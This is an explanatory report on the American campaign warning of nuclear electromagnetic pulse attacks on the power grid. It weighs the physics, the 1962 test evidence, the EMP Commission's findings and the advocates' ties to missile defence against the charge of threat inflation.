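# The Campaign over Electromagnetic Pulse and the Charge of Threat Inflation

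## What is an electromagnetic pulse, and what counts as inflating a threat?

An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) is a burst of electromagnetic energy that can disrupt or damage electrical equipment. Lightning and some purpose-built radio-frequency weapons produce one, but this report concerns the pulse from a nuclear weapon exploding roughly 30 kilometres or more above the ground. People below would receive no radiation from the weapon, and if it exploded in space they would feel no blast. The pulse would still reach power lines and electronics everywhere within sight of the explosion, an area covering most of a continent if the weapon exploded a few hundred kilometres up.

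Since the late 1990s, a network of American officials, think tanks, novelists and politicians has warned that a single weapon used in this way could destroy the US power grid and kill most of the population. Critics accuse the campaigners of threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as more likely, more severe or more certain than the evidence supports. The campaigners reply that government and the electric utilities have neglected a real danger. Nobody has attacked a country with EMP, so both sides argue from physics, laboratory work and a handful of nuclear tests in 1962.

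### How one explosion makes three pulses

Engineers divide the pulse into three successive parts, E1, E2 and E3. The most detailed open account of E1 is *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010), written for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. E1 begins with the weapon's gamma rays, which typically carry only about 0.1 per cent of its energy. They travel downward until the air is dense enough to stop them, at an altitude of 20 to 40 kilometres, where they knock electrons off air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons in unison, and their motion forms an electric current that radiates a wave towards the ground, much as the current in a transmitting antenna does.

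The usual reference waveform for E1 has a peak of 50 kilovolts per metre (kV/m). It rises from 10 to 90 per cent of that peak in about 2.5 nanoseconds and stays above half of it for 23 nanoseconds. Savage and colleagues compare this with the signal a mile from a 10,000-watt FM radio station. The E1 field is 73,500 times stronger, but the station delivers the same energy to each square metre about every three minutes. E1 does harm because it raises the voltage in a wire too quickly for many ordinary surge protectors to respond, and the voltage can then upset or destroy the electronics at the wire's end. The exposed parts of the grid are the relays and control computers in substations and the insulators and small transformers on local lines.

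The figure of 50 kV/m applies to the worst spot on the ground. In one 75-kilometre-high burst modelled by Savage and colleagues, the average peak over the whole exposed area was about a tenth of the maximum. The maximum is also debatable. *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research* (Horton, 2019), which summarises work at the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), used both the standard 50 kV/m and the 25 kV/m that Los Alamos National Laboratory had calculated for a notional one-megaton weapon.

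A bigger bomb does not make the E1 field much stronger. The gamma rays that create the field also make the air conductive, which limits the field to a maximum strength that quite small weapons can approach.

E2 follows, from about a microsecond to a second after the explosion. At around 0.1 kV/m, it resembles a nearby lightning strike, which grids are already protected against. Horton expected it to have no effect on the transmission system. However, the Congressional Research Service's *High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and High Power Microwave (HPM) Devices* (2008) notes that E1 may already have wrecked the protective devices when E2 arrives.

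E3 has a different cause and can last for minutes. In its first phase, the "blast", the expanding fireball conducts electricity and pushes the Earth's magnetic field lines aside. In the "heave" that follows, a patch of hot, ionised air beneath the burst rises and drags the field lines with it. The moving field sets up a voltage along the ground of some tens of volts per kilometre, but the peak value is disputed. *Comparing the Impact of HEMP Electric Field Waveforms on a Synthetic Grid* (Lee and Overbye, 2018) mentions two peaks used in earlier grid studies, 24 and 40 volts per kilometre. Horton used 35, again from Los Alamos. The EMP Commission, which Congress created in the defence act for fiscal 2001 to assess the threat, arrived at 85. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (EDTF, 2019), an Air Force group, pointed out this gap in its review of EPRI's work.

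A field of 35 volts per kilometre is more than a million times weaker than E1 at its reference peak, but the voltage accumulates along a long transmission line. Over 100 kilometres it reaches 3,500 volts, enough to drive a slowly changing, nearly direct current through transformers designed for alternating current. The transformers may overheat, or the voltage across a region may sag until the system collapses. E3 has little effect on an unplugged phone or laptop because neither is connected to a long line.

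Unlike E1, E3 depends on the weapon's total energy. In *EMP/GMD Phase 0 Report*, a Los Alamos review, Rivera, Backhaus and colleagues (2016) sorted possible bursts by height and yield and identified a class that produces considerable E1 but little E3. This matters for almost every popular scenario. A story in which terrorists burn out a continent's large transformers with one crude bomb assumes a small weapon, which would be easier to obtain, but the damage of a large one. The EDTF objected to any suggestion that serious effects require a megaton weapon, and the physics supports that objection for E1.

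### What happened in 1962

In the best-known test, Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific near Johnston Atoll on the night of 8 July 1962, Hawaiian time. In Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, burglar alarms and air-raid sirens went off, a microwave telephone link failed and some street lights went out.

The street lights became the standard proof that EMP can damage civilian equipment, but hardly anyone examined them closely for more than twenty years, until Vittitoe (1989) did so in *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?*, a study from Sandia National Laboratories. About 30 strings of lights had failed, roughly 1 per cent of the lights in use. A severe storm typically knocked out about four strings, so chance was unlikely to explain the failures. No bulbs had burned out. Only the fuses had failed, each a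 little smaller than a quarter and made of two lead discs with a thin washer between them, and repair crews could file the discs clean and put them back. Vittitoe calculated the voltage that the pulse would have induced in one of the circuits and concluded that EMP caused the damage, with voltages just at the threshold for blowing the fuses. Whether a circuit failed depended partly on its angle to the incoming wave.

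That result gives some support to both sides, since the effect was real but small. Savage and colleagues quote a calculated current of 140 amps in the failed strings and an estimated failure level of 14 amps, which is hard to reconcile with a 1 per cent failure rate and with Vittitoe's threshold. Their warning against using Hawaii to predict effects on the mainland is better supported. The islands lay near the outer edge of the exposed area, where the field was far below its maximum. They had no long transmission lines for E3 to act on, and their equipment used vacuum tubes and heavy electromechanical relays.

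Soviet tests in the same year are closer to the scenario that worries people because they took place over land, in Kazakhstan. The weapons were smaller than Starfish Prime, at about 300 kilotons. Details reached the West only after the Cold War, when the Russian scientist Vladimir Loborev described the damage at a conference in 1994. According to Savage and colleagues, he reported damage to an overhead communication line, a buried line more than 600 kilometres from the point beneath the burst, diesel generators, and power-line insulators, which failed so badly that some lines fell to the ground. Savage and colleagues attribute the two communication failures partly to the later, slower pulses and the other damage to E1. This is stronger evidence than a few blown fuses, but it comes third-hand, from a thinly settled region with antiquated equipment, and does not include a count of what survived.

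The record of high-altitude tests ends in 1962. Before then, physicists had badly underestimated the pulse. Hans Bethe's 1957 calculation ignored how the Earth's magnetic field turns the electrons, so test crews set their instruments for a weak signal and the actual pulse drove them off the scale. A correct theory arrived only in the mid-1960s. By then the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had sent American and Soviet testing underground, and microchips were not yet in common use. No one has exposed a modern substation to a real high-altitude pulse, let alone a network of thousands. Engineers can inject pulses into single devices and model the effects on the wider network.

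Modelling needs an agreed pulse to start from, and civilian users got one late. The EMP Commission's *Recommended E3 Waveform for Critical Infrastructures* (2017) based its E3 estimate on measurements from two of the Soviet tests, explaining that the military's worst-case waveforms were not available for commercial use. Only in January 2021 did Energy Secretary Brouillette, in a memorandum in *Physical Characteristics of HEMP Waveform Benchmarks for Use in Assessing Susceptibilities* (2021), recommend E1, E2 and E3 values for civilian agencies and industry, almost sixty years after Starfish Prime.

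In an appendix on myths, Savage and colleagues write that some people expect the end of the world as we know it and others expect nothing much, and that "both extremes are not very believable". The remark carries some weight because their firm, Metatech, had done much of the EMP Commission's technical analysis and was hardly sceptical of the threat.

### The sun as a stand-in

Geomagnetic storms are a partial natural substitute for E3. In these storms, charged particles and magnetic fields from the sun disturb the Earth's own field, which drives slow currents through long lines much as E3 does. The storm of March 1989 blacked out the province of Quebec. Physics Today (2009) reported that the blackout lasted nine hours and that one extra-high-voltage transformer was damaged beyond repair.

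The comparison has limits. A solar storm produces no E1, so Quebec's operators restored the system with their relays, computers and telephones intact, which they might not have after a nuclear burst. The 1989 storm was also smaller than two others that Rivera and colleagues list, in 1859 and 1921. Still, the grid failed and recovered quickly, with little permanent damage, which shows that a blackout does not imply the destruction of a grid.

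### What scholars mean by threat inflation

The term comes from the study of foreign policy, and the Iraq war of 2003 brought it into wide use. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define it as an attempt by elites to arouse more concern about a threat than "a disinterested analysis would justify". The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann had earlier proposed a stricter version. For Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, any one of four signs is enough:

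- claims beyond the range that disinterested experts would find plausible;
- a steady run of worst-case assertions about matters that have little to do with one another;
- a double standard that lets alarming evidence through more easily than reassuring evidence;
- circular reasoning, as when officials inferred Saddam Hussein's weapons from his hostile intentions and his intentions from the weapons.

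The second sign applies particularly well to EMP, because a forecast of national ruin depends on several separate assumptions. The attacker must have the weapon and choose to use it, the field must be near its maximum over the places that matter, the equipment must fail at that level, and repair crews must be unable to replace it. If, for illustration, three such assumptions were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance of being true, all three would be true one time in a thousand. An analyst who takes the worst value for every assumption describes an outcome far less likely than any one of them. The odds change if the assumptions depend on each other, as some would after a nuclear attack.

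Kaufmann also asked why open debate had failed to weed out bad claims. Much of the answer is control of information. Shortly before Congress voted on the war, the White House released part of an intelligence estimate on Iraq but withheld forty caveats and dissents, including the State Department's conclusion that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were not meant for nuclear work. The public learned of the omissions only in July 2003, after the invasion.

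Some of the sources were also interested parties. The government was paying for intelligence from defectors linked to an Iraqi exile group that stood to gain from Hussein's fall. A chapter on threat inflation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank sceptical of military spending, argues more generally that special interests dominate debates about risk because a policy's benefits go to a few while its costs are spread thinly over everyone else. EMP specialists have long joked about this. Vittitoe printed a table of mock quotations in which the Defense Nuclear Agency, a Pentagon body, says that "EMP emphasizes employment".

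Scrutiny was also weak. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002, and by Kaufmann's count none questioned the administration's claims about Hussein's intentions or the supposed nuclear threat. Opponents feared looking weak, reporters relied on official sources, and friendly think tanks could always produce an expert to contradict a critic. Kaufmann also blames the administration for shifting the debate from whether Iraq could be contained in its region to whether it would attack Americans at home, and the shock of 11 September 2001 for making people less sceptical of any warning.

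EMP fits this account only in part. The Iraq claims came from a White House that had both secret information and authority. The EMP dispute has interests on both sides, since makers of protective equipment would profit from a mandate and utilities would have to comply with it. Some of the relevant data are classified, which hampers everyone outside the government.

Realists in international relations, who stress how little states can know of each other's intentions, raise a serious objection to the concept of threat inflation. They hold that leaders are sensible to prepare for the worst. As Thrall and Cramer report their view, an estimate may look inflated in hindsight even though nobody could have said at the time which estimates were plausible and which were inflated. The objection is strong when a claim concerns what a foreign government might do, but much weaker when it concerns the voltage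 at which a relay fails, which a laboratory can measure. Psychologists add that people tend to interpret new evidence as supporting what they already believe, so someone may inflate a threat sincerely.

The opposite error, threat deflation, presents a danger as smaller, or as more certain to be small, than the evidence supports. One group can make both errors at once. Kaufmann notes that the officials who exaggerated Iraq's weapons also dismissed the risks of the war, promising a short and cheap occupation.

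### A test for both sides

A warning about EMP is inflated if it goes beyond the evidence available at the time, whether or not an attack ever happens. This test is fairer than judging by motives, which are hard to prove, or by outcomes, which are a poor guide when the event is rare. More than sixty years without an EMP attack do not show that the warnings were inflated, and an attack tomorrow would not vindicate someone who had announced a death toll without evidence. A warning that was fair in 2004 may become inflated if its author repeats it unchanged after results from better experiments are available. The same test applies to claims that understate the threat, so an official who promised that the grid would withstand a pulse before anyone had tested the equipment also went beyond the evidence.

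The test works only on one claim at a time, and warnings about EMP usually contain three: that an attack is possible, that it is likely, and that its effects would be catastrophic. Physics and the existence of nuclear-armed missiles establish that the major nuclear powers could carry out an attack, but not that every group in the scenarios could. Whether an attack is likely depends on intentions and deterrence, which work with relays can't assess; a government that fires a nuclear weapon over the United States has to reckon with nuclear retaliation. Judging whether the effects would be catastrophic requires engineers first, and then people who can estimate how long cities last without power. Horton thought a regional voltage collapse was possible but widespread damage to large transformers was unlikely.

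Speakers easily shift between these claims. A campaigner who is challenged on the death toll may answer that Starfish Prime was real, which neither side disputes. A critic may argue that no sane government would launch such an attack and leave the impression that the grid would survive one.

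## Who has campaigned over EMP, and what did they want?

The campaign began in Congress. On 16 July 1997 Curt Weldon, a Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on military research, held a partly public hearing on EMP. One witness, the physicist Lowell Wood of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, could not recall Congress ever opening a hearing on the subject to the public before. The transcript, the House Committee on National Security's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) to U.S. Military Systems* (1997), already contains much of what campaigners and critics have argued since.

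Weldon told the witnesses that he had known little about EMP until that year, and that Roscoe Bartlett had pushed him to look into it. Bartlett, a Maryland Republican, was a physiologist who had worked at Johns Hopkins University. He had asked Gary Smith, the director of its Applied Physics Laboratory, for advice, and had spoken to House Speaker Newt Gingrich, who wanted a briefing that same afternoon.

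Smith testified that a pulse would have pronounced effects on civilian systems, but that their extent was hard to estimate and protecting everything was probably not feasible. Wood, who was more alarmed, called the country's lack of protection "national scale masochism" and thought a single pulse might put several trillion dollars' worth of infrastructure at risk. When Owen Pickett, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked what Congress should do, both men gave similar answers, saying that the equipment should be tested first so that people could argue from numbers. Robert Marsh, a retired general who chaired a presidential commission on infrastructure, accepted that an attack could be devastating but thought one so unlikely that his commission was planning no special measures against it.

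Weldon asked Marsh for the intelligence behind that judgement. The request was fair, because when Weldon had asked the intelligence agencies for their latest material on EMP, they had sent ten-year-old documents. Peter Vincent Pry, who wrote them, had since left the CIA and now worked for Weldon's committee. He later became the campaign's best-known figure.

Weldon also described the attack that worried him, in which a North Korean commander explodes one weapon of 1 to 10 kilotons 250 miles above the United States, kills nobody directly and dares the president to respond. Minutes earlier George Ullrich, deputy director of the Pentagon's Defense Special Weapons Agency, had told Weldon that damaging the whole country from that height would take 1 to 2 megatons, at least a hundred times the yield in Weldon's scenario. E1 aside, Weldon had given a new nuclear power's small bomb the effects of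 a superpower's large one. Marsh replied that getting such a missile over the middle of the country was impractical, but did not address the size of the weapon.

### How Congress created the Commission

Two years later Bartlett held a hearing of his own. He opened it by describing a meeting in Vienna about five weeks earlier, where he and Weldon had joined American and Russian legislators who were trying to end the war over Kosovo. Vladimir Lukin, a former ambassador to Washington who chaired the Russian parliament's foreign affairs committee, told them that if Russia really wanted to hurt the United States, it could launch a missile from the sea, explode the warhead at high altitude and shut the country down "for a month or two", as Bartlett recounted in the House Committee on Small Business' *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (1999). By 2005 Paul Weyrich, a co-founder of the Heritage Foundation,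 a conservative think tank, was saying that Lukin had threatened a six-month shutdown, according to a profile of the EMP Commission by Militarist Monitor, a website hostile to the campaign.

Wood testified again. Bartlett explained that the thriller writer Tom Clancy had introduced them, describing Wood as the smartest man the government had hired. Another witness, Gordon Soper, had recently left the Pentagon for a small defence research company. He granted that an attack was "not very likely" and would be difficult to carry out, but thought the possible damage justified a careful review. He wanted government and industry to protect the systems the country could not do without, plan how to restart others after a collapse, and accept some risk for the rest. He also asked Bartlett for stable research budgets, which firms like his needed to train successors to an ageing generation of specialists.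 This request was openly self-interested, but the rest of his advice was more measured than most of what followed.

Weldon returned to the subject that October, with Bartlett on his subcommittee, in the House Armed Services Committee's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to U.S. Military and Civilian Infrastructure* (1999). The following May the House passed a defence bill whose Title XIV would set up the EMP Commission. Spencer (2000), in the Heritage Foundation paper *America's Vulnerability to a Different Nuclear Threat*, names Bartlett as the provision's author. Pry's admirers give him more of the credit. In *The Passing of Dr. Peter Vincent Pry*, the Substack writer dpyne writes that Pry persuaded Weldon to sponsor the law. The two accounts are compatible, since all three men worked on the same committee.

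The law required the Commission to assess the threat from hostile states or groups that could obtain both nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles within 15 years, the vulnerability of military and especially civilian systems, the country's ability to recover, and the feasibility and cost of hardening. Graham (2008), the Commission's chairman, explained in *Statement Before the House Armed Services Committee* that the Secretary of Defense appointed seven of the nine members and the director of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) appointed the other two.

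William Graham had been President Reagan's science adviser and had served on two earlier commissions under Donald Rumsfeld, one on ballistic missiles and one on space. Both had urged the government to take those dangers more seriously. Wood and Soper joined him, as did John Foster, a former director of Livermore, and Joan Woodard, deputy director of Sandia, another nuclear weapons laboratory. Militarist Monitor objects that the members had close ties to defence contractors, and the Commission's own published biographies support this. Foster was a consultant to Northrop Grumman, and Henry Kluepfel was a vice-president of the contractor SAIC. People who understood nuclear effects had mostly learned about them through defence work, so a commission with no such ties would have known much less. The Commission had less expertise in electricity. Only one member, Earl Gjelde, had managed a large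 power system, the federal Bonneville Power Administration in the Pacific Northwest. He had also served on the board of EPRI, whose later research the campaigners would attack.

### What the Commission found

The EMP Commission's *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2004) described EMP as one of a small number of threats that could put American society seriously at risk. The Commission judged that the power system was almost certain to collapse across the exposed region, and that a single attack might degrade at least 70 per cent of the nation's electrical service at once. The failure would spread to telecommunications, banking, fuel, food and water, which would each need the others to recover. If the outage lasted long enough, the country might permanently lose some of its ability to support its population.

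Campaigners quoted the EMP Commission's warnings, but the other half of its report is optimistic. The commissioners thought that government and industry could bring the danger below the level of national catastrophe "reasonably and readily", at a modest cost over three to five years. Manufacturers could harden new control equipment at the design stage for 1 to 3 per cent of its price. Refitting equipment already in use might cost ten times as much, so the Commission wanted only critical units refitted.

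The Commission's nine recommended steps began with intelligence, interdiction and deterrence, and most of the rest concerned civilian infrastructure. It wanted utilities to protect the components that take longest to replace, such as large transformers, turbines and generators, and to keep enough monitoring equipment working to know what had failed. It also wanted them to train operators to recognise an EMP attack, because an operator who mistook one for an ordinary fault might make the damage worse. The Commission pointed to the north-eastern blackout of 1965, when the sudden shutdown damaged a generating unit in New York City and kept it out of service for nearly a year. It wanted the Department of Homeland Security to take charge, report regularly and pay for research. The commissioners noted that many of these measures would also help after a storm, an accident or ordinary sabotage.

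The commissioners did not try to judge whether an EMP attack was more or less likely than other kinds of attack, so their work cannot be cited as proof that one is likely. They looked for capabilities that an adversary might plausibly have by 2018 and that a prudent official could not exclude. They defended this method by quoting the strategist Thomas Schelling's remark, written about Pearl Harbor, that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. That warning is sensible, but it gives no reason to think that any particular unfamiliar event is probable. The Commission also strayed from its own limits when it wrote that the country's weakness "invites attack", which is a claim about likelihood.

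The EMP Commission's *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008) examined the country's infrastructure sector by sector. It drew on new tests that the commissioners had funded after discovering how little anyone had tested modern electronics. Engineers used a government simulator to test the kind of control systems that run power stations, pipelines and factories. Ethernet cables were an important route for the pulse into the equipment, and the affected systems would have needed manual repair. The simulator did not reproduce every feature of a real pulse, so the Commission had to use analysis and judgement to apply the results to an attack.

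The Commission based its darker conclusions of 2008 on what would happen after the pulse. American factories no longer made some critical grid components, and ordering them from abroad took up to a year in normal times. Utilities keep enough repair crews for routine work and borrow more from neighbouring utilities in an emergency, but an EMP attack would leave those neighbours dealing with emergencies too. The Commission concluded that if significant parts of the system stayed down for a substantial period, "many people may ultimately die". It thought such an outcome likely after an attack unless the country prepared. The claim that 90 per cent of Americans would die comes from Graham's testimony to Congress that July, not from this conclusion.

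The commissioners wrote in an appendix that Iraq had been a state of concern when the Commission began, but that its capabilities were no longer a concern thanks to "actions taken by the Coalition". By 2008, American inspectors had long since reported that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme at the time of the invasion.

### Revival and end

Congress had already re-established the Commission once, in the defence act for fiscal 2006. The members stayed the same, but the Congressional Research Service (2006) noted that the name dropped "High Altitude" and added "Attack". After its 2008 report the Commission lapsed for about seven years, until section 1089 of the defence act for fiscal 2016 revived it. The law professor Robert Chesney, in *What Does the NDAA Say About Cyber?*, pointed out that the new mandate was wider. It covered non-nuclear EMP weapons, similar effects from natural causes,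 and how adversaries might plan to use EMP in war.

The revived EMP Commission finished collecting information in June 2017, according to its *Assessing the Threat from Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (2017), though a dispute over secrecy delayed the release of its work. The Defense Department planned to let the commission expire that September. On 12 October, Graham and Pry still signed as chairman and chief of staff in *North Korea Nuclear EMP Attack* (2017), a statement to a House subcommittee that called the North Korean danger "An Existential Threat". North Korea had helped their case a few weeks earlier by announcing a hydrogen bomb that it said could be used for a powerful EMP attack.

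That autumn Congress provided for a twelve-member successor. The Washington Examiner's *New worries about apocalyptic EMP attacks give congressional committee fresh life* (2017) reported that it would study the "nature, magnitude and likelihood" of the threat. The task now included likelihood, which Weldon and Marsh had argued about twenty years earlier.

### The private groups

When the Commission lapsed after 2008, its staff and supporters continued campaigning outside government. Pry became president of EMPACT America, a non-profit that wanted Congress to restore the Commission and pass laws to protect the grid. In September 2009 it held a conference in Niagara, New York, that drew about 800 people. Steuben Foods, a food processor near Buffalo, co-sponsored the conference. Its owner, Henry Schwartz, told the Associated Press that he was living in fear for the first time in his life, and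 he planned to drill gas and water wells so that his plant could keep running in a crisis.

*The EMP Threat*, by the political scientist Robert Farley (2009), a critic, gives the fullest account of the conference. Weldon, by then out of Congress, gave the opening address. The main speaker, Mike Huckabee, a former Republican presidential candidate popular with Christian conservatives, compared people who doubted the danger to those who had not believed that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor. Gingrich and Bartlett appeared by video. Gingrich thought EMP might be the country's greatest strategic threat, and that without preparation "we would basically lose our civilization in a matter of seconds".

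Several of the panels had little to do with electrical engineering. Clifford May of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and Frank Gaffney of the Center for Security Policy, who both supported missile defence, led some of these panels. Speakers also came from Act for America, a group preoccupied with radical Islam, and from the Claremont Institute, which ran a website promoting missile defence. Farley's list of participants shows that the issue had gained a following in one wing of American politics, but not that the engineering was wrong.

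Pry later led the EMP Task Force. Supporters date the group to 2009, but a biography at OurEnergyPolicy suggests a later start. It says the Task Force was newly established when Cynthia Ayers became Pry's deputy, after she had retired from the National Security Agency in 2011 and then worked for EMPACT America. The Task Force on National and Homeland Security's *Call to Action* (2021) describes the group as a tax-exempt non-profit and an "official Congressional Advisory Board" recognised by the Ethics Committee.

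The title suggests more official standing than the group had. The EMP Commission, by contrast, was established by statute, had members appointed by senior officials, and was required to report. The House Ethics Committee interprets the rules of conduct for members, including what outside help they may accept. Its recognition could mean at most that members were free to take the group's advice. It would not give the group public money or a mandate, or make the group's opinions those of Congress. Pry used the same title for a second organisation that he directed, the United States Nuclear Strategy Forum.

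Pry's connection with the Commission was also easy to misread, and a listener could easily have taken his opinions as a private campaigner for the findings of a public inquiry. The 2008 report lists him as the staff liaison with Congress, not as one of the nine commissioners. Yet *Peter Pry*, a biography at The Cipher Brief, says he "continues to serve" on the Commission "like his fellow commissioners", despite a lack of congressional funding. U.S. Congress records show that a House committee introduced him as a witness from the "Congressional EMP Commission" in the 2013–14 session, when no such commission was operating. In 2017 the Washington Examiner called him a commission member and a former congressman, though he was neither.

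Graham sat on an advisory council of the Center for Security Policy, as did Weldon and Senator Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican who also supported the campaign. Foster and George Baker, a member of the Commission's staff, joined a separate group with a confusingly similar name. JINSA, a Washington think tank concerned with American and Israeli security, describes it on its page *EMP Task Force*. Bryan Gabbard, one of the group's co-chairmen, worked for the same company as Soper. There were few specialists, and the same names appear on official reports, at private conferences and in the newspapers. Agreement among these bodies therefore provides much less independent confirmation than their number suggests.

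The Center for Security Policy also runs the Secure the Grid Coalition, in which Pry took part. The coalition's *Speed to Power on a Firm Foundation* (2025) contains one of the campaign's few public statements about money. It says the coalition's parent organisation takes no funding from governments, foreign sources, the electric industry or companies involved in protecting the grid. If accurate, that answers the suspicion that makers of surge protectors are behind the campaign. The statement does not identify the organisation's funders, and its wording would not rule out a missile contractor.

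### Politicians and the press

Some Democrats were also concerned about EMP. Pickett had welcomed the first hearing as long overdue. Another Democrat on Weldon's subcommittee, Neil Abercrombie of Hawaii, had watched the sky light up over Oahu during Starfish Prime and called it the most sobering experience of his life. James Woolsey, who had directed the CIA under President Clinton, became Pry's regular co-author. Trent Franks, an Arizona Republican, and Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, chaired the Congressional EMP Caucus, an informal group of House members. In Maine, Andrea Boland, a Democratic state representative, proposed a law to protect the grid, and the Secure the Grid Coalition reported that legislators in other states were using it as a model.

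The publicity was much more lopsided. Steven Corneliussen, a media analyst at the American Institute of Physics, examined it in *Conservative media sustain alarm about a possible electromagnetic-pulse catastrophe* (*Physics Today*, 2016). In March 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had published a dry report on solar and man-made electromagnetic "risks". Conservative outlets called these risks "threats". A *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece treated the report as an alarming account of bureaucratic failure. In *National Review*, Woolsey, Graham, Pry and two other former officials wrote that North Korea had shown it could kill most Americans with an EMP attack. The *Washington Free Beacon*, *PJ Media*, *American Thinker* and the *Daily Caller* also ran pieces. The only 2016 mentions of EMP that Corneliussen found in the *New York Times*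 were in transcripts of Republican presidential debates.

Corneliussen also noted exceptions. The *Washington Post* published two articles, one playing down the nuclear danger while stressing solar storms, and the other proposing an underground transmission network that would resist EMP and also carry wind and solar power. *Slate* had run a piece the year before that questioned the alarm only mildly. He did not count articles systematically, so his survey cannot show how large the imbalance was, but it suggests that liberal outlets were more willing to discuss grid failures caused by solar storms than those caused by nuclear attack.

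Some conservative editors were also unconvinced. Farley found that Fox News and the *Weekly Standard*, a hawkish magazine, had stayed away from Niagara, as had the *Times*, the *Post* and CNN. An editor at the *Standard* told him he was more interested in "dangerous scenarios that might actually happen".

### Was it really about missile defence?

Farley argues that the movement campaigned mainly to advance missile defence. If even the smallest nuclear power could destroy the United States with one or two warheads, the country would need a shield that let nothing through, and perhaps a policy of striking first. Nick Schwellenbach, a former researcher at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, told him that EMP was "almost a perfect solution" to any argument against missile defence.

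There is good evidence that the campaign was linked to missile defence from the beginning. Weldon introduced the 1997 hearing as, to some extent, a follow-on to his subcommittee's work on missile defence, which had included sending every member of Congress three publications in three months. Three years later Spencer wrote that protecting all of America's civilian electronics was "fiscally not feasible", so the best protection was a system that could destroy the missile in flight.

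The threat of EMP was also an argument for an especially ambitious missile defence. Defenders have a last chance to hit a warhead aimed at a city as it comes down through the atmosphere, but a warhead meant to produce EMP explodes in space, perhaps before it has crossed the coast. Spencer therefore doubted that the 100 interceptors then planned for Alaska would be enough, and called for weapons on land, at sea and in orbit that could strike a missile soon after launch. His proposal was close to the Strategic Defense Initiative, which Reagan had announced on 23 March 1983. In 2009 two other Heritage writers, Jena Baker McNeill and James Carafano, proposed an annual EMP Recognition Day on the anniversary of that announcement, when Congress would work without electricity or food to get a taste of life after an attack.

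High Frontier, a group formed in the 1980s to promote Reagan's plan, made the same connection. Henry Cooper, who directed the Strategic Defense Initiative and later led High Frontier, wrote about EMP with Pry. The group's website lists a panel on the EMP threat and Gingrich's endorsement of a grid-protection bill alongside a conference on sea-based missile defence and a recording of Reagan's speech.

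The charge fits the Commission much less well. Farley overstated its 2004 report in writing that it had urged the government to expand missile defence. None of the nine steps in the report's strategy calls for a national missile shield. The report does call for "vigorous interdiction and interception efforts" against the delivery of nuclear weapons, which could include such a shield, and it lists missile defence among the capabilities that American forces would need in a regional war. But most of its practical advice is about transformers, spare parts, training and emergency communications, which does little to make the case for missile defence.

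Advocates could also point to their public requests for measures other than missile defence. In a 2014 *Wall Street Journal* article, Woolsey and Pry recommended surge arrestors, metal shielding and small local grids, and cited a Commission estimate that protecting the national grid would cost about $2 billion. The Secure the Grid Coalition wrote to press the Department of Energy about solar storms, which no interceptor can stop, in 2020, 2022, 2024 and November 2025. Campaigners who cared only about missile defence would have had good reason to leave out solar storms, because protecting transformers from them also makes a nuclear attack less damaging and so weakens the case for a missile shield.

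The two remedies depend on opposite assumptions about the cost of hardening. Spencer's argument required it to be unaffordable, whereas the Commission insisted that the nation could afford it. Spencer was discussing protecting every civilian system and the Commission only the critical ones, which explains part of the difference, but the campaign never settled on a price. Militarist Monitor attributes to the 2004 report a proposal to spend $20 billion to $200 billion over 20 years on several kinds of infrastructure, at least ten times the figure that Woolsey and Pry quoted for the grid alone. Hardening is an obvious bargain at the low price, and a missile shield then needs some other justification, but Spencer's objection starts to look reasonable at the high price.

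A third demand was for military action. In May 2009 Gingrich told the annual conference of the American Israel Public Affairs Committee that three small nuclear weapons could end all electricity production in the United States, and that he therefore favoured "taking out Iranian and North Korean missiles on their sites". Gaffney took a similar position, according to Farley. Woolsey and Pry wrote in 2013 that a "surgical strike" to stop North Korea from developing a long-range missile had never been more urgent. In 2004 the Commission wanted the means of carrying out an EMP attack added to the list of threats that the government was seeking out and destroying. According to the Washington Examiner, by 2017 Graham and the Commission were recommending that the president declare that an EMP attack would justify a pre-emptive or retaliatory nuclear strike.

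This third demand makes exaggeration more dangerous. If campaigners overstate the case for surge arrestors, the public buys some equipment it may not need, but most of it will still be useful in a solar storm. A war begun on an overstated estimate of what one North Korean warhead could do would bring no such benefit.

Farley's charge fits Heritage and High Frontier well, since both had supported missile defence for years before they took up EMP. It goes too far when applied to the whole network, which also produced the Commission's recommendations and the coalition's letters about solar storms. Pry and Woolsey wanted the grid hardened and were also willing to support bombing North Korean missile sites, and there is no sign that they saw either demand as a cover for the other.

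### After Pry

Pry died in the summer of 2022, aged 68. In *Farewell to a Tireless Advocate for National Security*, a Heritage Foundation tribute, Spoehr (2022) wrote that the few Americans who knew about EMP probably had Pry to thank. Pry had been the link between the congressional hearings, the Commission, the EMP Task Force and the opinion pages. Since his death, the public campaign has continued in at least two places, with different demands.

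The Secure the Grid Coalition still writes to energy officials about equipment. In the press, the leading voice in 2025 was William Forstchen, whose novel *One Second After* had made an EMP attack familiar to many readers. In January of that year President Trump signed an executive order for a national missile shield, soon known as Golden Dome. It would begin with long-range interceptors and might later add directed-energy weapons in space. In March Forstchen issued a press release calling the plan "our only hope" against EMP, and Seapower reprinted it as *Golden Dome ‘Only Hope Against the Existential Threat of an EMP Attack,’* (2025). On Fox News he compared the shield to a homeowner's insurance policy and said he wanted the government to act within the year. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s Golden Dome dream would protect US against electromagnetic pulses, expert says* carried the argument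 Spencer had made in 2000, that the interceptors must destroy a missile before it gets over the United States.

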